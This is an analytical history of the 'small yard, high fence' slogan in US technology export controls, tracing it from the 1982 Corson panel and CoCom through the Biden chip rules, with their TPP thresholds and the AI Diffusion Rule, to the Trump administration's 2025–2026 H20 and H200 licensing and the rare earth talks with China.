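# "Small yard, high fence": the slogan behind US technology export controls on China

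## What the phrase means and where it came from, 1982 to 2018

"Small yard, high fence" is a slogan in US technology policy for restricting only a few technologies, but restricting them strictly. The yard is the set of technologies, buyers, uses and countries that the restrictions cover, and the fence is how strict the restrictions are. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, used the image for the administration's limits on selling advanced technology to China, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares those limits with their Cold War predecessors. The idea was by then about forty years old and had begun as a complaint about how Washington was trying to keep technology from the Soviet Union.

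### How an export control works

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the State and Defense departments oversee weapons and military services (Abramson, *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul*, 2010), while the Commerce Department oversees dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for these controls and administers the Commerce Control List. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*, the list gives detailed specifications of equipment, materials, software and technology likely to need a licence.

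An exporter looks the product up on the list, then considers where it is going, who is buying it and what for. If the rules require a licence, the exporter applies, and officials decide under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval or of denial. The height of the fence depends largely on that presumption, because two exporters can file the same paperwork for the same machine and one will almost always get the licence while the other almost never will.

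BIS can also apply the licence requirement to particular buyers. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which is usually refused. In May 2019 BIS added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates. From then on, any item under BIS's regulations needed a licence to go to Huawei, but *File 301-A · Chip Controls* notes that chips from Taiwanese factories were not American items, so Huawei could still buy them. BIS closed this gap a year later by rewriting the foreign direct product rule, which dated from 1959 and extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The rewritten rule covered chips that foreign factories made for Huawei on American machines.

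That change can be seen as raising the fence, because it closed a route to a buyer already under restriction, or as enlarging the yard. Kevin Wolf, an export control official under President Barack Obama, pointed out in *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* that it also covered goods that were not sensitive and "not on the control list".

### Two claims, and the reasons for joining them

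The slogan contains one claim about scope and another about strictness, and the two are logically independent. A government could cover few goods and enforce the rules loosely, or cover thousands and enforce them strictly. Most of the documents that use some version of the image link the two claims with an argument about attention.

If inspectors are scarce, each item added to the control list takes some of their time away from the others, so a bigger yard means a lower fence. Robert Gates (2010) made this argument from experience in *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security*. He became the CIA's deputy director for intelligence in 1982, and his duties included tracking forbidden transfers of US technology. He soon found that the list of controlled technologies had outgrown the agency's capacity to watch them, and that analysts were chasing things "you could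 buy at Radio Shack", the American chain of electronics shops. *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of U.S. Export Controls* reports that in 1987 members of an expert panel learned on a field trip that US customs officials were spending much of their time trying to police exports of personal computers, which factories around the world were mass-producing and shops were selling for cash.

The other reason is that controls can slow innovation. *Balancing the National Interest*, the same National Academies panel's report, argues that controls reduce American firms' sales, which may leave them with less to invest in new products, including ones the military needs. Firms that expect controls may not bother to develop a technology. The panel formally found, more generally, that the scope of the controls undermined their effectiveness.

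These two reasons need not apply to the same items. A product can be very useful to a rival's armed forces and also fund its maker's next generation of research. Under the attention argument, the government should guard that product, but under the innovation argument, doing so reduces the money for research, perhaps by a lot. The slogan obscures this conflict as long as the critical items bring in little revenue, which was a fair assumption for missile parts but is a much worse one for advanced chips.

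### The Corson panel's test

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration was alarmed at how much Western technology the Soviet Union was acquiring, and some officials wanted to restrict what scientists could say in public. In August 1982 the Pentagon had nearly 150 papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego a few days before it opened. The National Academies had meanwhile set up a 19-member panel led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, to work out where restrictions made sense. The panel included a former director of the National Security Agency and a former under secretary of defense, and some members received intelligence briefings at the highest level of secrecy.

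Their report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), accepted that the Soviet Union had gained militarily from Western technology, through purchases, espionage and third countries. But in the serious cases it examined closely, the panel saw no documented example of a loss that came directly from open scientific communication. It recommended leaving university research free of any restriction unless the research involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

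1. The technology is developing fast, and basic science turns into applications quickly.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or else it is dual-use and the work concerns production processes.
3. Getting it would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries whose controls are equally secure.

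To pass the test, a field had to meet all four criteria. Research on monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made copies of a single antibody) was moving quickly in 1982, but it failed the test because the panel saw no way for it to yield a significant military advance. Aerodynamic design had obvious military importance but also failed, because the field was mature and developing slowly. Both would have passed if meeting any one criterion had been enough. Microelectronics was the panel's most visible example of a field with areas that might pass.

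The fourth condition deserves more attention than it usually gets because it concerns what a control can achieve rather than how dangerous a technology is. The panel observed that the United States had a monopoly on only a fraction of all technology, and that even perfectly effective American controls would close one channel among many. On this view, an item that a rival can buy elsewhere does not belong in the yard, however critical it is.

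The panel proposed fairly modest restrictions for the sensitive areas. Work that had to stay secret should be classified and carefully guarded. For the grey area between classified and open work, it proposed clauses in research contracts that would bar nationals of designated countries from the project and give the funding agency 60 days to comment on a manuscript, without the power to order changes.

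The image came a few months later, when Corson (1983), in the *Physics Today* article *What price security?*, summed up one of the panel's suggestions as building "high walls around narrow areas that are clearly defined". No earlier use of the metaphor in export control has come to light. Corson was criticizing the Militarily Critical Technologies List, which Congress had ordered as a guide for export controls. It ran to some 700 pages, and much or all of it was secret, so exporters could face heavy fines under rules whose basis they were not allowed to read. The National Academies panel called for the list to be cut drastically, but Corson did not expect that to happen soon.

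The criteria applied to university research and would need some adaptation to cover machine tools or chips. Still, an official who applied them would have to justify each restriction on four counts, which the slogan alone does not require.

### CoCom's list shrinks

For over forty years the Western allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia, and its targets included the Soviet Union, the Warsaw Pact and China. On 2 May 1990, when communist governments in Eastern Europe had fallen or were falling, the White House announced that it would ask CoCom for "higher fences around fewer goods". It proposed removing 30 of the 120 categories on CoCom's industrial list, substantially narrowing another 13, and then writing a much shorter core list from scratch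 (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990).

The United States wanted to lift export controls on all computers with a processing data rate of up to 275 megabits per second, which included most off-the-shelf personal computers. That rate was half of the "China Green Line", the limit for licensing to China, which CoCom was then treating more leniently than the Soviet bloc.

According to *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Multilateral Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991), CoCom agreed in June 1990 to shorten its export control list by 33%, and the United States and sixteen allies agreed in Paris in May 1991 on a further 50% cut. If the second cut applied to what the first had left, about a third of the original list remained. Controls ended on most of the computers the United States was exporting and shrank considerably for microprocessors, machine tools and aircraft.

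The yard clearly did get smaller. The lesson is limited, though, because the allies cut the list while their main adversary was falling apart and after many of the technologies had spread so widely that controlling them was pointless, which made it easy to be selective. There is also less evidence that the fence got higher. Washington asked its allies to recommit to common standards of enforcement, but it kept a presumption of approval for genuine civilian buyers of the items still on the core list. Two decades later Gates said that the international consensus behind CoCom had "completely collapsed".

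### The yard appears, 2010

People kept using the formula after the committee ended. In September 2001 Senator Phil Gramm, a Texas Republican, defended a bill to lift most controls on mass-market goods as "a higher wall around a smaller number of items", USINFO (2001) reported. Gramm argued that once people can buy a technology all over the world, it is too late to protect it. Senator Jesse Helms replied that the bill would weaken national security.

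President Obama ordered a review of the whole export control system in August 2009. In April 2010 the deputy defense secretary, William Lynn, told an aerospace industry gathering that the aim was "higher walls around fewer things", according to *Gates Pushes Arms Export Fixes* (2010). About a week later, on 20 April, Gates, by now defense secretary, argued publicly for the reform. The White House's *Fact Sheet on the President's Export Control Reform Initiative*, released the same day, gave the goal as "to build high walls around a smaller yard". This is the earliest known version of the slogan to use the word "yard". The White House put the words in quotation marks, so officials may already have been using them among themselves.

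The fact sheet describes a system with two control lists and three main licensing agencies, which had together issued almost 130,000 licences the previous year but could not see one another's. Gates said the government reviewed tens of thousands of applications a year for exports to European Union and NATO countries and approved well over 95% of them. It might approve the sale of an F-16 fighter and then require separate licences for the latches and lug nuts. A British transport plane had sat disabled in Australia for hours, although the spare part was available, because US law required the Australians to ask permission before fixing it. Gates wanted to stop spending effort on the easy 95% and concentrate on the remaining 5%.

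The 95% figure is good evidence that reviewing allies' purchases rarely changed the outcome, but weaker evidence that the reviews were useless, since a licence requirement can also discourage people from applying. The figure also concerns allies. Gates was proposing to make trade with friends easier, and he said little in the speech about how much to sell to a rival with which the United States already traded heavily.

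The reform took years. The first new rules, about 100 pages, date from October 2013, with hundreds more pages to follow (Pasco 2014). Transparency International Defence & Security looked at how often the State Department checked what had happened to exported arms. Checks rose from 1.3% of licence applications in fiscal year 2015 to 1.75% in 2016, then fell back to 1.3% by 2018, close to the level before the reform. These figures leave out the dual-use goods that Commerce controls, but they don't show higher walls around arms exports.

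### The 2018 article

The phrase in its present word order comes from *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*, a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article by Lorand Laskai of the Council on Foreign Relations and Samm Sacks of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, both think tanks. Laskai and Sacks wrote it to oppose decoupling, the forced separation of the American and Chinese technology sectors, which they saw as the Trump administration's real aim. The magazine *Majalla* later reprinted the article.

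They argued that the Cold War model no longer fitted. Soviet and American laboratories had worked separately, mostly on government money, whereas Chinese and American firms shared supply chains, investors and researchers, and ideas now travelled both ways. The American chip company Xilinx had just bought DeePhi, a Beijing start-up well regarded for its neural-network hardware. Qualcomm, Broadcom and Intel made substantial profits in China and put much of the money into research, so cutting off their sales there would reduce their ability to innovate. This was the same innovation argument made in the 1980s, except that the market at stake was now the rival's own.

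Laskai and Sacks approved of a new law that let the government screen Chinese state-backed investment in young American technology companies, but they wanted officials to use such powers "as a scalpel". They argued that before deciding how broadly to apply restrictions, policymakers should determine which technologies matter most to national security, and where China is furthest behind and so most likely to steal. Policymakers should also separate China's legitimate commercial ambitions from the subsidies and forced technology transfers that distort markets. They should then adopt a "small yard, high fence" approach, which Laskai and Sacks defined as being "selective in choosing technologies that need protecting" and "aggressive in safeguarding them".

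The article is mostly about investment, visas and research partners. It mentions export controls only briefly and proposes no list or threshold. Its questions are sensible, but unlike Corson's conditions, they can't be used to sort technologies until someone answers them.

Laskai and Sacks, who are often credited with coining the idea, attributed the phrase to Gates. But Gates's speech described "higher walls" around "fewer, more critical items" and mentioned neither a yard nor a fence. The yard appears in the White House fact sheet of the same day. The confusion probably started early, because a Fox Business report on the draft rules of December 2010, *Obama Fleshes Out Plan to Revamp Export Controls*, already attributed "higher walls around a smaller yard" to Gates. No text from before 2018 with the exact words "small yard, high fence" has been found. *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead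 of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (Medill on the Hill, 2024) more accurately called the image an Obama administration trope, though the fence imagery goes back to 1990 and the wall imagery to Corson.

From 1990 to 2010, officials nearly always phrased the slogan as a comparison: higher fences, fewer goods, a smaller yard. They used it about a list they meant to cut, so anyone could check the claim by counting the items on the old and new lists. The newer wording, "small", has no baseline, so an official can call the yard small even as the controls expand.

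## How the Biden administration used the phrase and wrote the chip rules, 2022 to January 2025

Joe Biden took office in January 2021 with the restrictions on Huawei already in force. The Trump administration had also put SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, on the Entity List in December 2020. These measures applied to named companies, and most other Chinese firms could still buy the fastest AI chips.

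For a year and a half the new administration said little in public about going further. In July 2021 Sullivan promised export controls "postured for intense technology competition", according to the White House transcript, but he did not name a technology to control or use the slogan.

### Sullivan's three speeches

The policy changed before the slogan appeared. On 16 September 2022 Sullivan told a technology summit that the United States had long followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. He said that this no longer suited the times and that, for certain technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large ...". Logic chips do the computing and memory chips hold the data.

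The slogan does not appear in the White House text of that speech. Sullivan did talk about being selective. He expected 80% of success to depend on 20% of technologies, and he named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as priorities for both investment and protection, but he did not single out a smaller group for export controls. He also praised the sweeping controls imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine as a way to wear down an adversary's forces over time. William Reinsch, a trade specialist, responded in CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag* that Sullivan was abandoning the long-standing policy of "higher fences around a smaller number of items", and complained that he had ignored the cost to American firms that rely on exports.

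Sullivan adopted the slogan less than a month later, when he presented the National Security Strategy on 12 October 2022. BIS had issued its first broad chip controls on China five days earlier. In the text published by the White House (2022), he recalled that think tanks and universities had been discussing "small yard, high fence" for years and added, "We are now implementing it." He put "chokepoints for foundational technologies" inside the yard.

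A chokepoint is something that many producers need and only a few suppliers can make. This is close to Corson's fourth condition, that the rival should have no other source. "Foundational" is a much looser test than the evidence Corson's panel wanted of a significant military advantage in the near term. A technology is foundational if many others depend on it, which is true of chips but also of many other technologies.

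Sullivan's third speech, on 27 April 2023, was about economic policy and gave the most reassuring version of the slogan. According to the White House transcript, he said the administration was protecting foundational technologies with "a small yard and high fence", and promised that export controls would stay focused on technology "that could tilt the military balance". He said the measures covered a "narrow slice of technology" and a small number of countries that were challenging the United States militarily. He rejected Beijing's charge of a technology blockade and pointed out that trade with China had set a record the previous year.

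The October and April speeches both use the slogan but give different tests for what belongs in the yard. For example, a machine for etching memory chips may well be a chokepoint for a foundational technology, but it affects the military balance only through several further steps.

In practice, seeking the largest possible lead expands the "yard" of controlled technologies, although a government could pursue that aim in only a few of them. Under the sliding scale, officials could stop controlling older products once American firms had moved on by a couple of generations. The new aim provides no obvious point at which to lift a control, while technical progress carries more products over any fixed threshold every year. A lead also depends on what the rival can make for itself, so the same reasoning extends from chips to the machines that make them and then to parts for those machines, and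 the September speech contains no principle for where to stop.

BIS also used the slogan, holding a session called "Small Yard, High Fence and China's Policy of Military-Civil Fusion" at its conference in March 2024. Lorand Laskai, who had co-written the 2018 article, was by then a senior adviser in the office of the under secretary who ran BIS. In the session's slides, which have the same title, Carney, Sieg and colleagues (2024) quote Sullivan's definitions from both speeches and deny that BIS was trying to impede China's economic development or put every Chinese organisation on the Entity List. They also quote the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, who called the 2022 rule the first time the United States had denied an entire country a suite of chips and equipment, and said, "We're going to continue to go in that direction."

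### October 2022: two tests for a chip

BIS presented the rules of 7 October 2022 as "targeted updates" in its press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), created a new category of restricted chip. A chip fell into it only if it met both of these conditions:

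1. Its processing speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
2. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

In BIS's example of the first condition, a chip reaches 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Chips can usually do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the bit length puts the two speeds on a common scale. The second condition matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links between chips leave them idle until data arrives.

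Exporters now needed a licence to send any such chip to China, with a presumption of denial. The earlier measures had targeted particular buyers. BIS said that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove barriers between civilian research and the armed forces, made it hard for sellers to tell which goods would end up in weapons programmes. If that is right, a rule that covers only known military buyers will miss many sales that help those programmes, so the yard has to include every buyer in the country.

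The rule also covered chip factories. It added certain chipmaking machines to the control list. A much broader provision required a licence to send any item under BIS's regulations, however ordinary, to a Chinese factory for use in making advanced chips, if the exporter knew the factory made them. Carney and colleagues summarise BIS's thresholds for advanced chips as roughly logic chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or better, storage memory with 128 or more layers, and working memory with features of about 18 nanometres or less. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories, for instance by servicing foreign machines that were otherwise outside BIS's authority.

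Two new foreign direct product rules extended these controls to advanced chips and supercomputer parts made abroad. BIS widened a third rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

The rules list few products, but the yard is considerably bigger if it includes everything an advanced factory might buy. BIS expected only about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, but that figure is a poor measure of the rules' scope because most applicants can expect a refusal.

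### October 2023 and three Nvidia chips

Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI models, only just met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which is 4% above the threshold. Its link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing power but a link of 400 gigabytes per second. Since a chip had to meet both conditions, the A800 needed no licence under the new category, and Nvidia could sell it in China.

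The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reported that officials had learned of chips that the first rule did not cover but that could train AI models nearly as well as those it did. The new rule dropped the link-speed test, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* notes, and sorted chips by two quantities instead.

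Total processing performance (TPP) is essentially the old measure renamed. BIS defines it as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so data sheet figures usually include that factor already. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern, non-planar transistors.

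A data-centre chip now needed a licence for China if it reached either of these limits:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of 5.92 or more

A less powerful group needed only advance notice to BIS, which had 25 days to object:

- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

The density limit was meant to stop buyers from replacing one big chip with several small ones. If Nvidia had divided an A100 into three equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would also have had a third of the area, so the density would have stayed at 6.04 and all three would have needed a licence. Four equal chips would not have needed one, because each would have had a TPP of 1,248, below the 1,600 minimum for the density limit.

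Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a large piece of silicon:

| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 312 | 312 | 148 |
| TPP (previous row × 16) | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| Chip area (mm²) | 826 | 826 | 814 |
| Performance density (TPP ÷ area) | 6.04 | 6.04 | 2.91 |
| Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 400 | 900 |
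| October 2022 limits | Over | Under | Under |
| October 2023 limits | Over | Over | Under |

The H20 fell outside both limits for the notification group. For chips of its density, the first limit starts at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20's was 2,368. The second starts at a TPP of 1,600 but requires a density of 3.2, and the H20's was 2.91. The H20's link was also faster than the A100's, but this no longer mattered because BIS had dropped its limit on link speed.

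Whether the 2023 revision raised the fence or enlarged the yard depends on how one defines the yard. If the yard is the ability to train advanced AI models, BIS closed a gap in the fence, because the A800 gave Chinese buyers nearly everything the A100 did. If the yard is the set of products that reach the published limits, BIS enlarged it to include the A800, which Nvidia had been selling lawfully. The new limits also covered chips with a third of the processing power specified in the original threshold.

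In its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced updates to "modify and reinforce" the 2022 restrictions, but it acknowledged in the rule itself that the new limits "expand the scope of control". Treating the updates as repairs to the fence seems to me to leave officials with too close to unlimited discretion unless they state the purpose precisely in advance, because any useful chip below the limits can count as a hole.

 

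In 2023 BIS extended its 2022 controls on these chips from China to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It wanted to stop diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a forbidden buyer through a permitted one. Licence applications for most of the added countries got a presumption of approval. In the slogan's terms, BIS had enlarged the yard and put a low fence around the new part to raise the fence around China. Sales to companies headquartered in China now needed a licence wherever in the world the chips were delivered. BIS also asked cloud companies how it might regulate remote access, in which a customer rents computing power on chips in another country's data centre instead of importing the chips.

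BIS exempted chips that were not meant for data centres and had a TPP below 4,800, so that the new limits would not cover more and more consumer products as technology advanced. This solved the problem with fixed thresholds described above, but only for consumer chips below that threshold.

On the same day, BIS added more chipmaking machines to the list. It had received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule, including one from a member of Congress who passed on a constituent's complaint that the rule was overly broad. BIS answered that it intended the controls to be "as focused as possible".

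### December 2024: memory and machines

The next large package took effect on 2 December 2024. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a law firm's summary, reports 140 additions to the Entity List and new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tool. Raimondo called the package the culmination of the administration's "targeted approach", MeriTalk reported.

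It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. China could design its own processors, but those processors needed this memory to perform well. BIS set the bandwidth limit at 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack, which all such memory then in production exceeded. The control applied only to memory sold separately, so Chinese companies could still get it already packaged with a processor, as in the H20, which carries 96 gigabytes.

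The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that BIS wanted more authority over foreign machines because Chinese factories had kept buying equipment from outside the United States, much of which relied on American technology or contained chips that did. BIS responded with two new foreign direct product rules. One brought certain chipmaking machines under US rules if they contained a chip made with American tools and were going to a factory that BIS had specially marked on the Entity List. BIS told exporters to presume that any chip met this description, because American tools were so common in chip factories. BIS largely exempted countries that could control such machines themselves, including Japan and the Netherlands.

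In pursuit of the largest possible lead, the administration extended the controls from chips to chipmaking machines, and then to the chips inside those machines. BIS had already argued in 2022 that China's ability to make advanced chips at home was a danger. By 2024, China's effort to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry had become the main justification for new controls. BIS tied its concerns to weapons and surveillance throughout, but it is hard to hold back an industry for military reasons without also holding it back commercially.

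BIS conceded in the same document that carefully calibrated controls tend to be more complex than broad ones. This weakens the old argument that a small yard saves officials' attention. A short list saves attention if an inspector can quickly tell what is on it, but the chip rules were narrow because of their many conditions and exceptions, which exporters and officials had to work through for each sale.

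### January 2025: foundries and the rest of the world

In its last full week the administration issued two more rules. One concerned foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC had made processors for a customer, and those processors later turned up in Huawei's AI hardware. BIS told foundries to presume that any logic chip of the 16/14-nanometre generation or better was a restricted AI chip. A foundry could overcome the presumption if BIS trusted the chip's designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (the A100 has 54 billion). The rule mostly raised the fence, since it shifted the burden of proof without changing which chips BIS restricted.

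The other was the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country and sorted countries into three tiers. Companies in 18 close allies could import the chips largely without restriction. China and other countries under US arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries got a national allowance measured in TPP, which BIS had originally devised to classify chips. The allowance was generally 790 million TPP in total through 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, which has a TPP of about 15,800. More chips were available to data-centre operators that BIS had approved.

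The rule also controlled the unpublished weights of AI models trained using at least 10²⁶ operations. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves.

Sullivan had said in April 2023 that the controls concerned a small number of countries intent on challenging the United States militarily. The countries with an allowance included Poland, a NATO member, and Switzerland. The administration still wanted, in part, to keep chips from reaching China, but Sullivan's statement no longer described which countries the rules covered. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, which left the Trump administration to decide whether to keep it.

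## What the Trump administration changed, 2025 to December 2026

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule that May, and by early 2026 it was considering licences for a chip far above the Biden limits. In November 2026 it imposed a control on Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. Biden's officials had only asked about such a control.

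### The H20 and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

In its first important chip measure, in April 2025, the administration told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip fell just under the October 2023 limits. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its link speed, a measure BIS had dropped from its thresholds in 2023. Officials imposed the requirement by notifying the company, so anyone judging the size of the yard by the published thresholds would have missed the change.

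On 13 May, two days before the compliance deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Industry and partner governments had protested against the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS promised a replacement but did not settle what it would contain. The original rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters had to work out which parts still bound them.

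BIS issued three guidance documents in the same week that it gave up on licensing chips for most of the world. Cui Fan, a Beijing trade economist who sits on advisory bodies of China's Ministry of Commerce, describes them in a chronology translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. BIS first announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, thereby claiming authority over how anyone used a Chinese product. After Beijing objected, BIS softened the press release to a warning about risks but left the guidance unchanged. A second document warned that using American chips to train or run Chinese AI models could have consequences.

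### Rare earths and the London talks

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earth metals and for magnets that contain them. Manufacturers use rare earths in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines, and China refines most of the world's supply. Beijing therefore controlled a chokepoint in Sullivan's sense. Licensing suits bargaining better than a ban, because officials can speed up or slow down approvals without changing the rules.

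The two governments agreed on a tariff truce in Geneva in May, and China promised to suspend or cancel its other countermeasures, but rare earth exports were slow to resume. Within weeks Washington had told three makers of chip design software to stop serving Chinese customers, paused licences for supplies to China's state aircraft maker and restricted exports of ethane, a gas that chemical plants turn into plastics. Cui cites press reports that these measures were meant to pressure Beijing over rare earths. That seems likely, since ethane does not fit any version of the yard that Sullivan described.

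Negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June. China agreed to review and approve rare earth applications that met its rules, and the United States agreed to lift a series of its restrictions. Cui argues that Washington had always treated export controls as a security matter closed to negotiation, and that London was probably the first time it gave ground. This overstates the novelty, because in 2018 Trump lifted a ban on American supplies to the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE after an appeal from President Xi Jinping. But that decision helped only one company, while the London talks covered whole categories of goods and included the commerce secretary, who oversees BIS.

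Once a government can trade away its export controls, it has a reason to impose more than it means to keep, so that it can exchange the extras for concessions. This works against keeping the yard small. It also makes the fence less credible, because the other side learns that enough pressure can lower it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 10 July, and four days later the company confirmed that the government was preparing to grant licences to sell the H20 in China again. In August the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales in China. This is an odd condition for a security control, because the payment does nothing to reduce the harm if the H20 would help China's armed forces, and there is little reason to require a licence if it wouldn't.

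Members of both parties in Congress objected. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, proposed what he called a rolling technical threshold. As Cui describes it, the United States would approve exports only of chips slightly better than the best China could make, while keeping China's total computing power below 10% of America's. This resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022, except that the limit would follow China's progress instead of America's. It would also have given officials a rule for when to stop controlling an older chip.

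Cui noticed that between July and August, Beijing went from hoping that Washington would ease the restrictions to worrying about the security of American chips and protecting Chinese chipmakers from them.

### The Affiliates Rule

Companies on the Entity List had always been able to buy through subsidiaries that BIS had not named. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together held at least 50%. If one listed firm owned 30% of a chip distributor and another owned 20%, the distributor now faced the same licence requirement as its owners.

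Cui estimates that the rule raised the number of restricted Chinese organisations from just over 1,100 to many thousands. It multiplied the number of buyers inside the yard overnight, though it could again be called a repair to the fence. The rule also complicates the old argument about attention, because it spared BIS officials the work of finding and listing subsidiaries one at a time and required exporters to trace their customers' ownership instead. Some American firms could not tell whether their trading partners were affected and suspended business with them.

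China answered on 9 October with controls that closely followed American models. It added more rare earths, battery materials and equipment to its licensing system. For the first time, it also claimed authority over certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or rare earth technology, following the logic of the US foreign direct product rule. It adopted a 50% ownership rule as well. Cui calls these measures reciprocal, which is a fair description of the legal tools. The economic threat was broader, because carmakers and electronics firms everywhere need these materials, while few companies outside the AI industry need an H100.

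Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October. China suspended its October controls for a year but kept its April licensing of rare earths. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

After an eighth round of talks, held in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026, BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule until 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). China extended by two months its suspensions of a ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026) and of measures against 11 on its "unreliable entity list" (Global Times, *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months*, 2026). If the Affiliates Rule closes a real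 gap in the controls, Washington has left that gap open for more than a year to preserve the truce.

### The H200: many licences, few chips

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20 and more than three times the 4,800 at which the Biden rules required a licence.

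That requirement stayed in place, so the yard kept its size, but BIS lowered part of the fence in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications to export chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the limit to fit products already on the market. Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, well above the limit.

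Bureau of Industry and Security attached conditions to the new treatment:

- The chip must be commercially available in the United States, and sales to China must not reduce the supply for American customers.
- The total processing performance shipped to China for a given product may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, including for unauthorised remote access.
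- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

The second condition allows large exports. A company that had sold a million H200s in the United States could send up to 500,000 to China.

The government also wanted 25% of the proceeds. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect the money as a tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why officials chose this route.

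By July 2026 Washington had approved a wider group of Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but shipments were still negligible (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Beijing was by then also requiring import licences, which it granted case by case, and the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company was understood to have a US licence for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

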